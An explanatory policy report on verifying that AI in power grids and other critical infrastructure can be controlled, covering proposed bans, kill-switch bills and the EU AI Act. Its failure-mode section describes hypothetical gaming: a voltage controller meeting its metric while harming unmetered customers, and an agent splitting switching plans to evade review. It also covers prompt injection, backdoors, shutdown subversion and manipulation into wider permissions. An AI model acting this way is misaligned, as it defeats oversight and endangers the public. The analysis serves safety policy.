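# Controllability requirements for AI in critical infrastructure: what verification would need and why it is hard

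## AI in critical infrastructure: what it does and what can go wrong

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The organisations that run these systems have long used statistical software. They now also buy machine learning, and some have begun to try AI agents that plan and carry out work through other software. A controllability requirement would keep such AI out of service until someone had shown that authorised people or devices can constrain, redirect, override or stop it in time to prevent harm. How hard that is to show depends on what the AI does, which equipment it can reach and how it might fail.

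Governments define critical infrastructure differently. NIST, the US standards institute, lists 16 American sectors, including dams, chemicals and emergency services. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists 11 for the European Union, including space and public administration. Electricity is on both lists and is especially important because most of the other sectors need it. NIST describes how a fault in a microwave communications link could leave a transmission grid's control system unable to monitor the grid. A large generator then drops offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts that reach refineries, water treatment works and pipelines.

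### The layers of a control system

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and move physical equipment. It includes the device that opens a valve and the computer that controls that device, but not a utility's billing software, which is ordinary information technology.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the voltage at a substation. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the engineers want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, then makes the correction. For voltage, the actuator is often a tap changer, which alters a transformer's winding ratio in small steps. The sensor measures the new voltage and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the equipment follows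 fixed settings, as a pump on a timer does. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

Many such loops sit under layers of supervision. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, describes these layers using a common scheme called the Purdue model. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers, which are small computers in the substation or pumping station. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and the screens that control-room staff use to watch a process and change its set points. Level 3 covers a whole site or region and keeps its historical data. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business network, with its email, maintenance tickets and planning software. Where equipment is spread over a wide area, as on a power grid or a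 pipeline, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from the field and carries commands back from a control centre.

A protective relay monitors a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. According to NIST, most devices of this class carry local programming that lets them act without direct instructions from the control centre. A relay can still disconnect a faulty line after a program higher in the control system has made a mistake, provided that the program could not change the relay's settings. But a relay responds only to the conditions it was set for, so it will not block a switching operation that is electrically normal but cuts off a hospital.

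The layers also run at very different speeds. Control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds to minutes, and NIST points out that people may be unable to meet the faster timings reliably, which is one reason for automating the loops. Control-room staff work more slowly. According to a report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, operators on the North American grid must run a real-time reliability assessment every 30 minutes, using software that analyses what would happen if equipment failed. A rule that a person must approve every action is workable at that pace, but not in the control loops at the lowest layer.

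### Advice, closed-loop control and agents

The uses of AI in infrastructure differ in how directly the output reaches the equipment.

The most common use of AI in critical infrastructure is to advise people. A model forecasts demand, flags a transformer that may soon fail or recommends an action, and a person decides what to do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of the main Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that give control-room staff insights and recommendations in real time. According to survey figures in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. Deloitte's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities found that inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management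 were the most mature applications, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. All three sources rely on companies' accounts of their own AI use, though the two surveys have similar findings.

In closed-loop control, the model's output goes to an actuator with no person in between. The most visible example is Waymo's driverless cars, which steer and brake for themselves, although a taxi fleet is at the edge of what "critical infrastructure" covers. CISA's guidance says that some modern local controllers in industrial plants run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. Larger projects are under way. Enlit World reported that DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, and Siemens Energy had entered the second stage of an AI plant controller project. Another PNNL report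 lists a system for emergency grid control that uses deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. That system is research, and there is no evidence that it runs a live grid. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, an analyst's note on grid operations, says that real-time autonomous control is still limited because of security, regulatory and operational risks, but gives no percentage.

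An agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out through software, using its own login or a borrowed one. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of its interconnection studies, which establish whether the grid can take a new power plant or a large new customer. These studies are planning work and don't involve live control of the grid. AWS says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours (T&D World, *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*). Conventional software still runs the physics simulations, and Duke's engineers make the final decisions.

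The word "agent" is a poor guide to how much a system can do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article, compares two pilots. In one, at a distribution network operator, software built on a language model requests missing documents by itself and adds information from them to the planning data, which specialists then check. In the other, the Fraunhofer research institute has built an "agent" for grid control rooms with read-only access, so it is in effect an assistant. The article concludes that access rights matter, regardless of department. That seems right, and it means an agent in a planning office can deserve more scrutiny than one in the control room.

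The number of agents with credentials on control networks is unknown. S&P Global found that energy companies had invested in agents faster than other industries, but investment is only a rough indicator of access. Regulators are only starting to track utilities' AI use. New York's utility regulator voted in September 2026 to make utilities report their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The Connecticut attorney general's office knows that utilities use AI but says the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In CISA's guidance, large language models, the text-trained models behind most current agents, are typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network.

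### Learned controllers and general-purpose agents

Two quite different kinds of system stand behind these uses, and much of what follows turns on the difference.

A learned controller is a machine-learning component trained for one control task with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. It might take in forty voltage readings and output one of three commands: raise, lower or hold. Training determines its behavior by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, so an engineer cannot learn what it will do just by reading the code. The engineer can, however, list every command it can give and state the range of every input. There are far too many combinations of inputs to test one by one, but engineers can describe the space they form using mathematics and statistics.

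A general-purpose agent is built on a broad AI model and acts through software tools. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, distinguishes such systems from narrow AI by their ability to adapt in context, reason across mixed sources of information and use external tools. An agent can receive any text as input and respond with any sequence of queries, messages, file edits and form submissions that its accounts permit. The same input can also produce different outputs, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. According to *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a model in a safety-critical system should be accurate for its intended use and always give the same output for the same input. Carchidi reports the view of the defence analyst Mary Cummings that language models fail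 on both. As of March 2026, he found language models largely absent from safety-critical work, because testers struggle to anticipate the variety of conditions such a model will meet.

The two systems also differ in what limits their power. A controller can operate only the devices that engineers connect to its outputs. What an agent can affect depends on its account permissions, any software flaw it could use to bypass them, and what it can persuade people to do in writing.

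### An invented example: the network operator

A hypothetical network operator distributes electricity to 400,000 homes and businesses. It has bought two AI products, a learned controller that keeps the voltage within limits and a general-purpose agent that drafts and submits switching plans. A switching plan is an ordered list of breaker and switch operations that takes equipment out of service so that a crew can work on it safely, and later brings it back. The order matters because a wrong step can black out a district or leave a line live while someone is working on it.

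| | Learned voltage controller | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Voltages at 40 metered points, power flows, the positions of taps and capacitor switches, every ten seconds | Network diagrams, maintenance tickets, equipment manuals, email from contractors, a read-only copy of live SCADA data |
| Can change | Transformer taps (one step at a time) and capacitor banks (on or off) | Draft plans, the control room's queue of submitted plans, messages to crews and contractors |
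| Has no permission to change | Circuit breakers, relay settings | Circuit breakers, relay settings, the approval status of a plan |
| Who acts on the output | The equipment, at once | Control-room staff, who approve a plan before SCADA carries it out |
| Updates | The vendor retrains it once a year | The developer replaces the underlying model several times a year |

The controller works in a closed loop at levels 1 and 2. The agent has one account on the company network and another on the server in the control network that holds the switching plans. It affects the breakers only through its plans, which determine which breakers open or close, and in what order, unless the staff who approve the plans notice a mistake.

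### Failure by error, by attack and by an unintended goal

An error is a failure in which the system gets something wrong without anyone intending harm. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi, who describes the episode, adds that so many failures at once appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Sharma and Pursiainen would call this an error of omission, in which a system fails to act when it should; in an error of commission, it acts wrongly. Errors can also develop gradually through drift, which CISA's guidance describes as a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. The invented operator's controller would face drift if thousands of customers installed solar panels. A language model can also fabricate information, so the agent might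 write a plausible switch number that belongs to another substation. The guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

Attackers can also cause failures deliberately. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical transmission operator that uses an AI assistant supplied by a vendor. An adversary tampers with a source the assistant consults, such as a manual or a vendor's advisory, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A staff member who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. At the invented operator, a contractor's email could carry hidden instructions to the agent, which is called prompt injection. The voltage controller reads no text, so an attacker would have to falsify its measurements or corrupt it before delivery. In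 the second kind of attack, which Sharma and Pursiainen describe, someone poisons the training data or implants a backdoor, and the model appears to work normally until a trigger activates the hidden behaviour.

A system can also fail when it is working competently and nobody is attacking it, because its goal differs slightly from the one people intended. Training and instructions only approximate what people want. If the vendor trained the voltage controller to keep the 40 metered points within limits, it could learn to do so by pushing the voltage out of range at the far end of a line, where there is no meter. If a manager told the agent to clear the backlog of switching requests, and plans with more than ten steps needed a second reviewer, the agent could split a long plan into short ones to avoid the review. Both examples are hypothetical, but general-purpose agents have exceeded their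 authority in real incidents.

Each of these failures calls for different evidence. Testers can estimate how often errors occur by sampling the conditions the system will meet. Such a sample is little help against an attacker, who will look for inputs it missed. A system with an unintended goal may score very well, because the tests measure a proxy for the intended goal.

This last difficulty is close to the distinction engineers make between verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its written specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. If the specification says "keep the 40 metered points within limits", the voltage controller can fully pass verification while overvoltage destroys the appliances of customers at the end of the line, a failure that only validation would catch. The problem starts earlier for the agent, because nobody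 has yet written a specification that covers everything that makes a switching plan safe in every state of the network and is precise enough to check the agent against.

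## Proposals to bar AI that cannot be shown to be controllable

A rule requiring proof of control before use would keep the hypothetical network operator's agent out of service for now, because nobody can yet specify exactly what the proof should show. Some organisations want such a rule anyway. Legislators have mostly drafted powers to halt an AI model after it has begun to misbehave instead. A few proposals limit what AI may do in particular places, such as a control room, whatever the size of the model. All of these proposals invoke human control, but an AI product could fully meet one and fail another.

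### Prohibition unless conditions are met

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) is a professional body with more than 3,000 members who study how people work with machines. Its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (5 March 2026) urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including power systems and transportation, unless it meets a list of conditions.

Some of the conditions are safeguards. People must be able to see what the system is doing and intends to do, which mode it is in, what its goals are and how well it is performing. The system must ultimately answer to human decision makers, stay within safety constraints and be protected against cyberattack and manipulation. The other conditions require testing to have shown that the system performs accurately in the setting where it will work, can detect and correct unexpected behaviour, and helps the people monitoring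 it to understand its decisions and respond to its errors.

HFES wrote the statement during a dispute over military AI in which, by its account, Anthropic lost its US government contracts for refusing to allow unconstrained use of its models. Most of the argument is therefore about defence, and power and transport appear only in the list. But HFES also cites a 2021 National Academies study that applies directly to infrastructure. It found that people who supervise automation tend to understand it poorly, lose track of the situation and let their manual skills decay. If that is right, an operator can't meet the oversight condition just by assigning someone to monitor the system.

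The HFES statement doesn't define AI, set a pass mark or name a body to judge whether a system has passed. Read literally, the prohibition would cover the demand-forecasting software that most utilities already use, although the society's evidence is mainly about AI that takes actions or that people rely on too heavily. The list also doesn't explicitly require that people be able to override the system or switch it off. Accountability to human decision makers may imply this, but that phrase doesn't give an engineer enough detail to test for it.

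The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a proposal for a federal law on 4 December 2026. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before AI systems are "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute argues that AI can enable cyberattacks, could help build chemical and biological weapons, and evades human controls. Its summary of the proposal mentions no infrastructure sector. The proposal focuses on dangerous models, whereas HFES is concerned with dangerous jobs, which can be given to models that are harmless on their own, such as a small learned controller that doses chlorine at a waterworks.

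The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in Britain were also seeking a ban. Like HFES's prohibition, the pause would require permission first, but it would apply to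 building models and would not affect the invented operator's voltage controller.

### Limits set by where the AI works

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception and evasion of oversight, has worked out in more detail how to regulate AI by the job it does. Its paper *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a practical reason for doing so. Operators know where they have installed a model and which accounts they have given it. The alternative is to measure what models can do and what they tend to do, then restrict the ones that look worst. Apollo considers this approach "not yet sufficiently mature", because researchers don't understand well enough how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

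In the full report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) therefore look at deployment context, affordances and permissions, an approach they call the DAP framework. The invented operator's agent shows how it would work.

Deployment context means the AI's task and the environment it works in. The operator first decides whether the context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure as an example, so the agent's context counts as high-stakes even though its work is paperwork. The operator then looks for failures that could cascade through connected systems, using threat modelling (working out who or what could cause harm, and how) and red teaming (having people attack the system on purpose). For instance, it would ask which hospitals, water pumps and mobile phone masts would lose power if a plan opened the wrong breaker.

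Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which an AI system can affect the world. For each one, the operator asks whether the task needs it, considers every action it makes possible and what harm could follow, and then narrows it as far as possible. The agent needs maintenance tickets to do its job. It is much less clear that it needs to message crews directly, and a premature message could send people to a line that is still live.

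Permissions are the authorisations to use those affordances. An account on the server that holds the switching plans is an affordance, and the right to put a plan in the control room's queue without review is a permission. The framework applies least privilege to permissions, an old computer security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The operator must also weigh the risks of reduced human oversight against the benefits of wider permissions. Stix and colleagues also warn that a more advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions.

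Auditors can check much of this today, because they can read a list of accounts and access rights without knowing anything about the model's inner workings. But the list is accurate only if the barriers that enforce it hold, and an agent that finds a software flaw may have access that no list records. The framework is also less useful for learned controllers. The voltage controller can move taps and switch capacitors, and it needs to do both, so the DAP analysis is quick but doesn't show whether the controller will operate them well.

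Stix and colleagues also don't expect the limits to hold by themselves. They predict economic and strategic pressure to give AI wider permissions in higher-stakes settings, until a single malfunction could trigger a serious loss of control. They advise delaying that condition where possible and, in some cases, not deploying the AI at all. They don't say how much remaining risk would justify refusal, so their framework can help reduce the risk but isn't enough by itself to determine which products to bar.

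Two California bills would turn limits of this kind into law. SB 833, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would cover any AI that a state agency uses to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, regardless of model size. According to *SB 833* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, a person would have to monitor the system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. A designated employee would assess the system's risks every year, including any that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage.

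However, the bill would let the agency review the AI's actions periodically if prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. Staff could easily approve the agent's switching plans in advance. The voltage controller acts too fast for prior approval and would get periodic review instead, so the AI closest to the equipment would have the weakest human check.

SB 833 passed the state Senate 37–0, but an Assembly committee was still holding it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. In February 2026 McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 1011, described in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). It would require human oversight when a utility uses AI in its electricity or gas infrastructure, with people involved in high-risk decisions. Unlike SB 833, it would cover private utilities.

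### A standing power to stop

Most of the remaining bills would let AI systems start work and give someone the power to halt them later. The most fully drafted is the American AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The sponsors cited the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

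The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would order the company to act, and the company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency explained that the bill would not give the government its own shutdown button. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and later go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu emphasises the graduated response,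 which runs from slowing a model down to a full shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the same month, has a wider purpose. It would create a federal system of audits for AI developers, with requirements that vary by revenue and resources, and the government would license the assessing organisations. It also includes a power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). WLRN reported that the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to write guidelines on finding agents in an organisation's systems, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, but the Act would not directly stop any agents.

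In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from the campaign group Control AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that the amendment would let a minister shut down AI systems or whole datacentres. Datacentre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not resume until they had taken mitigation measures and set up incident monitoring.

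California's recommendations of November 2026 would let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would also require checks beforehand. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the shutdown power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system, and that developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut them down. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order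 once the danger had passed.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has drafted its own bill. Politico made the details public, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* relays them in a hostile account. The bill would let the federal government block a model's release or continued operation, but only after a judge agreed.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who decides | Status when last reported | Source |
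|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Outside testing: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, pursuit of an unintended goal, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of CISA | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act | A company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | WLRN |
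| Stop Rogue AI Act | None; NIST writes guidelines | Nobody; it contains no stop order | Announced 9 September 2026, not yet introduced a week later | WLRN |
| UK amendment | A "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State; operators may go to the High Court | 11 MPs in support, no government endorsement, May 2026 | Computer Weekly |
| California recommendations | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of lost human control | State officials, with court review afterwards | Not binding; need legislation | UA.News |
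| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, escape from the developer's control or a cyberattack | Federal judges in Washington, on application by the Commerce Department | Offered to Congress | Truthout |

A power to stop an AI system is useful only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and gets the order carried out before the damage is done. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". Concealment from a monitor could count as an incident before anyone is hurt, but the casualty trigger requires ten deaths. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, while a bad switching plan on a distribution network causes harm within minutes of the first breaker opening.

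Most infrastructure failures would also fall short of these thresholds. Suppose the agent confuses two substations and staff approve a plan that blacks out a district for six hours. Nobody dies, and the loss comes to a few million dollars. Under Anthropic's draft, even a far larger blackout would not count if it came from a plain mistake, because the risk must involve a biological weapon, an escape or a cyberattack. The Kill Switch Act is broader, since its definition of lost control includes a model that disobeys instructions in a critical infrastructure setting. But the model must still be pursuing a goal nobody intended, which excludes an agent that gets a switch number wrong while trying to write a good plan.

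The stop order also applies to the model, not the plant. A developer that halts a model everywhere halts every utility's agent running on it at once, including those that were working properly. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version. But no provision requires operators to show in advance that their networks can run without the AI. California's demonstration and the British exercises would produce some evidence before an emergency, but that evidence would concern the developer's or datacentre's switch, which could work perfectly and still leave a control room with no usable plans.

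### Products below the thresholds

The Kill Switch Act covers a model only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Act also applies only if the company offers the technology to outsiders, through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

The invented operator's voltage controller would fall far below both figures because such a small model needs very little computing to train. A vendor could sell it to every utility in the country without coming near the threshold, yet it is the product that moves equipment with no person in between. The research system for emergency grid control that PNNL lists would probably fall below both figures too.

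The model underlying the agent may well have cost more than $100 million, in which case its developer would have a duty if its revenue were high enough. The vendor that built the switching product on top of the model would probably earn too little to be covered. The network operator would have no duty, because it doesn't offer the agent to outsiders. Legal responsibility would therefore rest with the developer, the company that knows least about the breakers. If the operator ran its own copy of a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) were public, the developer could not switch it off.

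These gaps may narrow, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions every year, taking account of what a system can do and how its developer releases the weights. It is unclear which companies California's measure would cover. The Governor of California describes baseline standards for all AI companies, but UA.News, relaying Anadolu, describes duties on major developers of advanced models. Only the first description would include a vendor of voltage controllers.

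A size threshold is a sensible way to identify models that might escape from their developer or help someone build a weapon. It selects the wrong products for infrastructure, because the harm there depends on what the AI is connected to.

### Who should carry the burden of proof

The deeper disagreement is about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute recommended that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems should have to prove that a system is suitable for release, and that independent auditors should have the authority to prohibit release if the developer can't.

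Suppose the voltage controller brings benefits worth $2 million a year, and a serious failure would cost those affected a total of $200 million. Leaving aside smaller risks, the controller is worth having only if the chance of such a failure is below 1% a year (2 ÷ 200). If tests can place the chance only somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, they cannot establish whether the controller is worth having. If the operator bears the burden of proof, the controller stays out of service until better tests bring the upper figure below 1%, whereas if the regulator bears it, the controller runs until someone shows that the true figure is above 1%.

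Most of the powers to stop an AI model put the burden of proof on the government. Homeland Security must determine that an incident has happened, California's officials would need compelling evidence, and under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. The model keeps running while there is doubt. A court hearing serves the legitimate aim of protecting companies from arbitrary orders, but it also exposes the public to more risk while the matter is in doubt.

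There are good reasons to reverse this for infrastructure. One is that the companies hold the information. The developer has the model's test results, the vendor has the design and the operator has the plant records, while some American officials don't yet know which utilities use AI. Another is that the costs of a failure fall on other people. If the network operator in the example keeps the $2 million but expects to pay only $20 million of the damage, it expects to profit from any controller with less than a 10% chance of failure, which is ten times the level at which the public starts to lose.

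Another reason is that an AI system gets harder to remove the longer people rely on it, as HFES's evidence on fading manual skills implies. A regulator who waits for proof of danger may find that withdrawing the system is dangerous too. In another bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report on the general dilemma. Acting early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible.

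It is less clear who should carry the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute would place it on the developer, while SB 833 assigns the annual assessment to the agency that runs the infrastructure. Once a product is in service, the operator seems the better choice, because only the operator can show that its staff can take over and that its plant can run without the AI. It would need the vendor's and developer's records to show this, and it could refuse to buy from a company that would not provide them.

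### Objections to proof before use

A strict rule would delay useful tools. AWS says Duke Energy's planning agents already save time on grid connections. California's transport department is testing generative AI for road safety, congestion and emergency response, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 833. If such tools work, spending a year proving they are controllable would mean slower grid connections and avoidable crashes, and nobody would be able to identify the particular people harmed by the delay.

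That objection is stronger against a prohibition as broad as HFES's wording than against a rule based on what the AI can access. A rule aimed at AI that changes equipment settings would not cover Duke's planning agents. A closed-loop controller can also run for months with its outputs disconnected while engineers compare its commands with what the existing system did. The operator forgoes the controller's benefits during the trial but gains evidence that it would otherwise have to gather while the controller was serving customers.

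Critics can also object that these proposals hold AI to a standard that nothing else has been shown to meet. Control-room staff make mistakes, and conventional protective relays fail to detect some faults. A regulator who bars an AI system with a known error rate may be keeping a worse arrangement whose error rate nobody has measured.

This seems right for ordinary performance, and HFES's conditions would be better if they included a comparison with current practice. But the comparison should be between a control room without the AI and the same control room after a year or two of relying on it, because the people change too. Failures of one widely used product are also more likely to coincide than errors by separate crews, as happened when Waymo's cars were stranded in San Francisco. And a controller that makes half as many errors as a person may still be the worse choice if nobody can disconnect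 it when it does err.

Another objection is that nobody could meet the condition, which would make a conditional ban a complete one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a version of this objection in June, in comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It said that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its evaluations for severe risks, its third-party audits and its conditions for government purchasing, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Apollo Research similarly argues that verifying that highly advanced systems will never cause a loss of control would require ruling out every unknown failure in advance, a standard that no complex technology has met.

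How much this matters depends on the claim a company has to prove. HFES asks for careful testing and validation in the context of use, not perfection. For the voltage controller, the company might only have to show that, within a stated range of conditions, it issues only permitted commands and staff can disconnect it within a set time. Engineers have some idea how to gather evidence for that, but they mostly don't know how to do so for the agent. A conditional rule would therefore keep the agent from submitting plans for some time, perhaps years. Supporters of the rule could reasonably accept that outcome. The institute's criticism is a stronger objection to a law written as if the methods were ready, because companies would then produce certificates that meant very little. The institute describes OpenAI's blueprint as "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A legislature could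 state those prerequisites, beginning with access limits that operators can apply now and adding tests as they become available.

The political objection comes from the White House. On 14 September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls from AI companies' own leaders for a slower pace, writing that strongly implemented regulation would bankrupt the companies and calling the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to WLRN. Later that month he told the UN General Assembly that his government would "encourage" AI, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. Requiring approval before AI is put into a power system would conflict with this position. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has also said that Congress can't rush AI legislation.

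Trump's argument is about the growth of the AI industry and fears of machines taking over the world, not about a utility that can't show how it would run its network after switching off an AI system. Governor Newsom replied that leaving regulation to the companies means "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", and he asked Congress to treat California's framework as a floor. For now, the states can do more than Congress seems willing to do. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Utilities can already write conditions like HFES's into their purchasing contracts without waiting for state or federal legislation.

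## What existing laws and standards already require

The European Union has already adopted the kind of rule HFES wants from Congress. Its 2024 AI Act bars companies from selling certain AI for infrastructure, or putting it into service, unless people can oversee, override and stop it. But that rule won't apply until December 2027, and the company that makes the product will check that it complies. American law requires much less of AI in infrastructure. The strictest control requirements now in force come from nuclear regulation, which was not written with machine learning in mind.

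### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which Annex III lists by use. Point 2 of the annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the invented network operator's two products.

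Whether the Act treats an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk then depends largely on whether the system is a "safety component". ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. On that reading, AI that detects smoke is high-risk, but AI that runs the pumps may not be, even though it could do more damage.

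The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety function. A component now has one if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or performance optimisation does not qualify, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines on infrastructure AI as a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk.

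Suppose the vendor of the voltage controller markets it as a way to cut energy losses. The vendor could argue that the controller optimises performance and that nobody intended it as a safety component. A regulator could reply that overvoltage can start fires, so the backstop applies. The regulator's reading seems better, since otherwise a vendor's marketing could determine whether the law applies, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

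The Act also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. The vendor could argue that its agent qualifies because it drafts switching plans for approval. The vendor would make the first judgement itself, but it would have to document its reasoning before selling the product and register the system in an EU database. National authorities could ask to see the reasoning.

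Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and trains. Their own sector laws cover them instead, and are to add equivalent requirements "in due course". The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people.

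Article 14 comes close to making controllability a legal condition of use, but it sets no limit on how long the system may take to halt or how long staff may take to notice that it should. It also concerns the safe state of the AI system, which may differ from that of the plant. If someone stops the voltage controller at 3 a.m. and the taps stay where they are, the controller is in a safe state, but some homes may have too little voltage by the evening peak. Article 14 doesn't require the network operator to show that it could run the network that evening without the controller.

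The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14's wording, but they postponed its start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, the start date is 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

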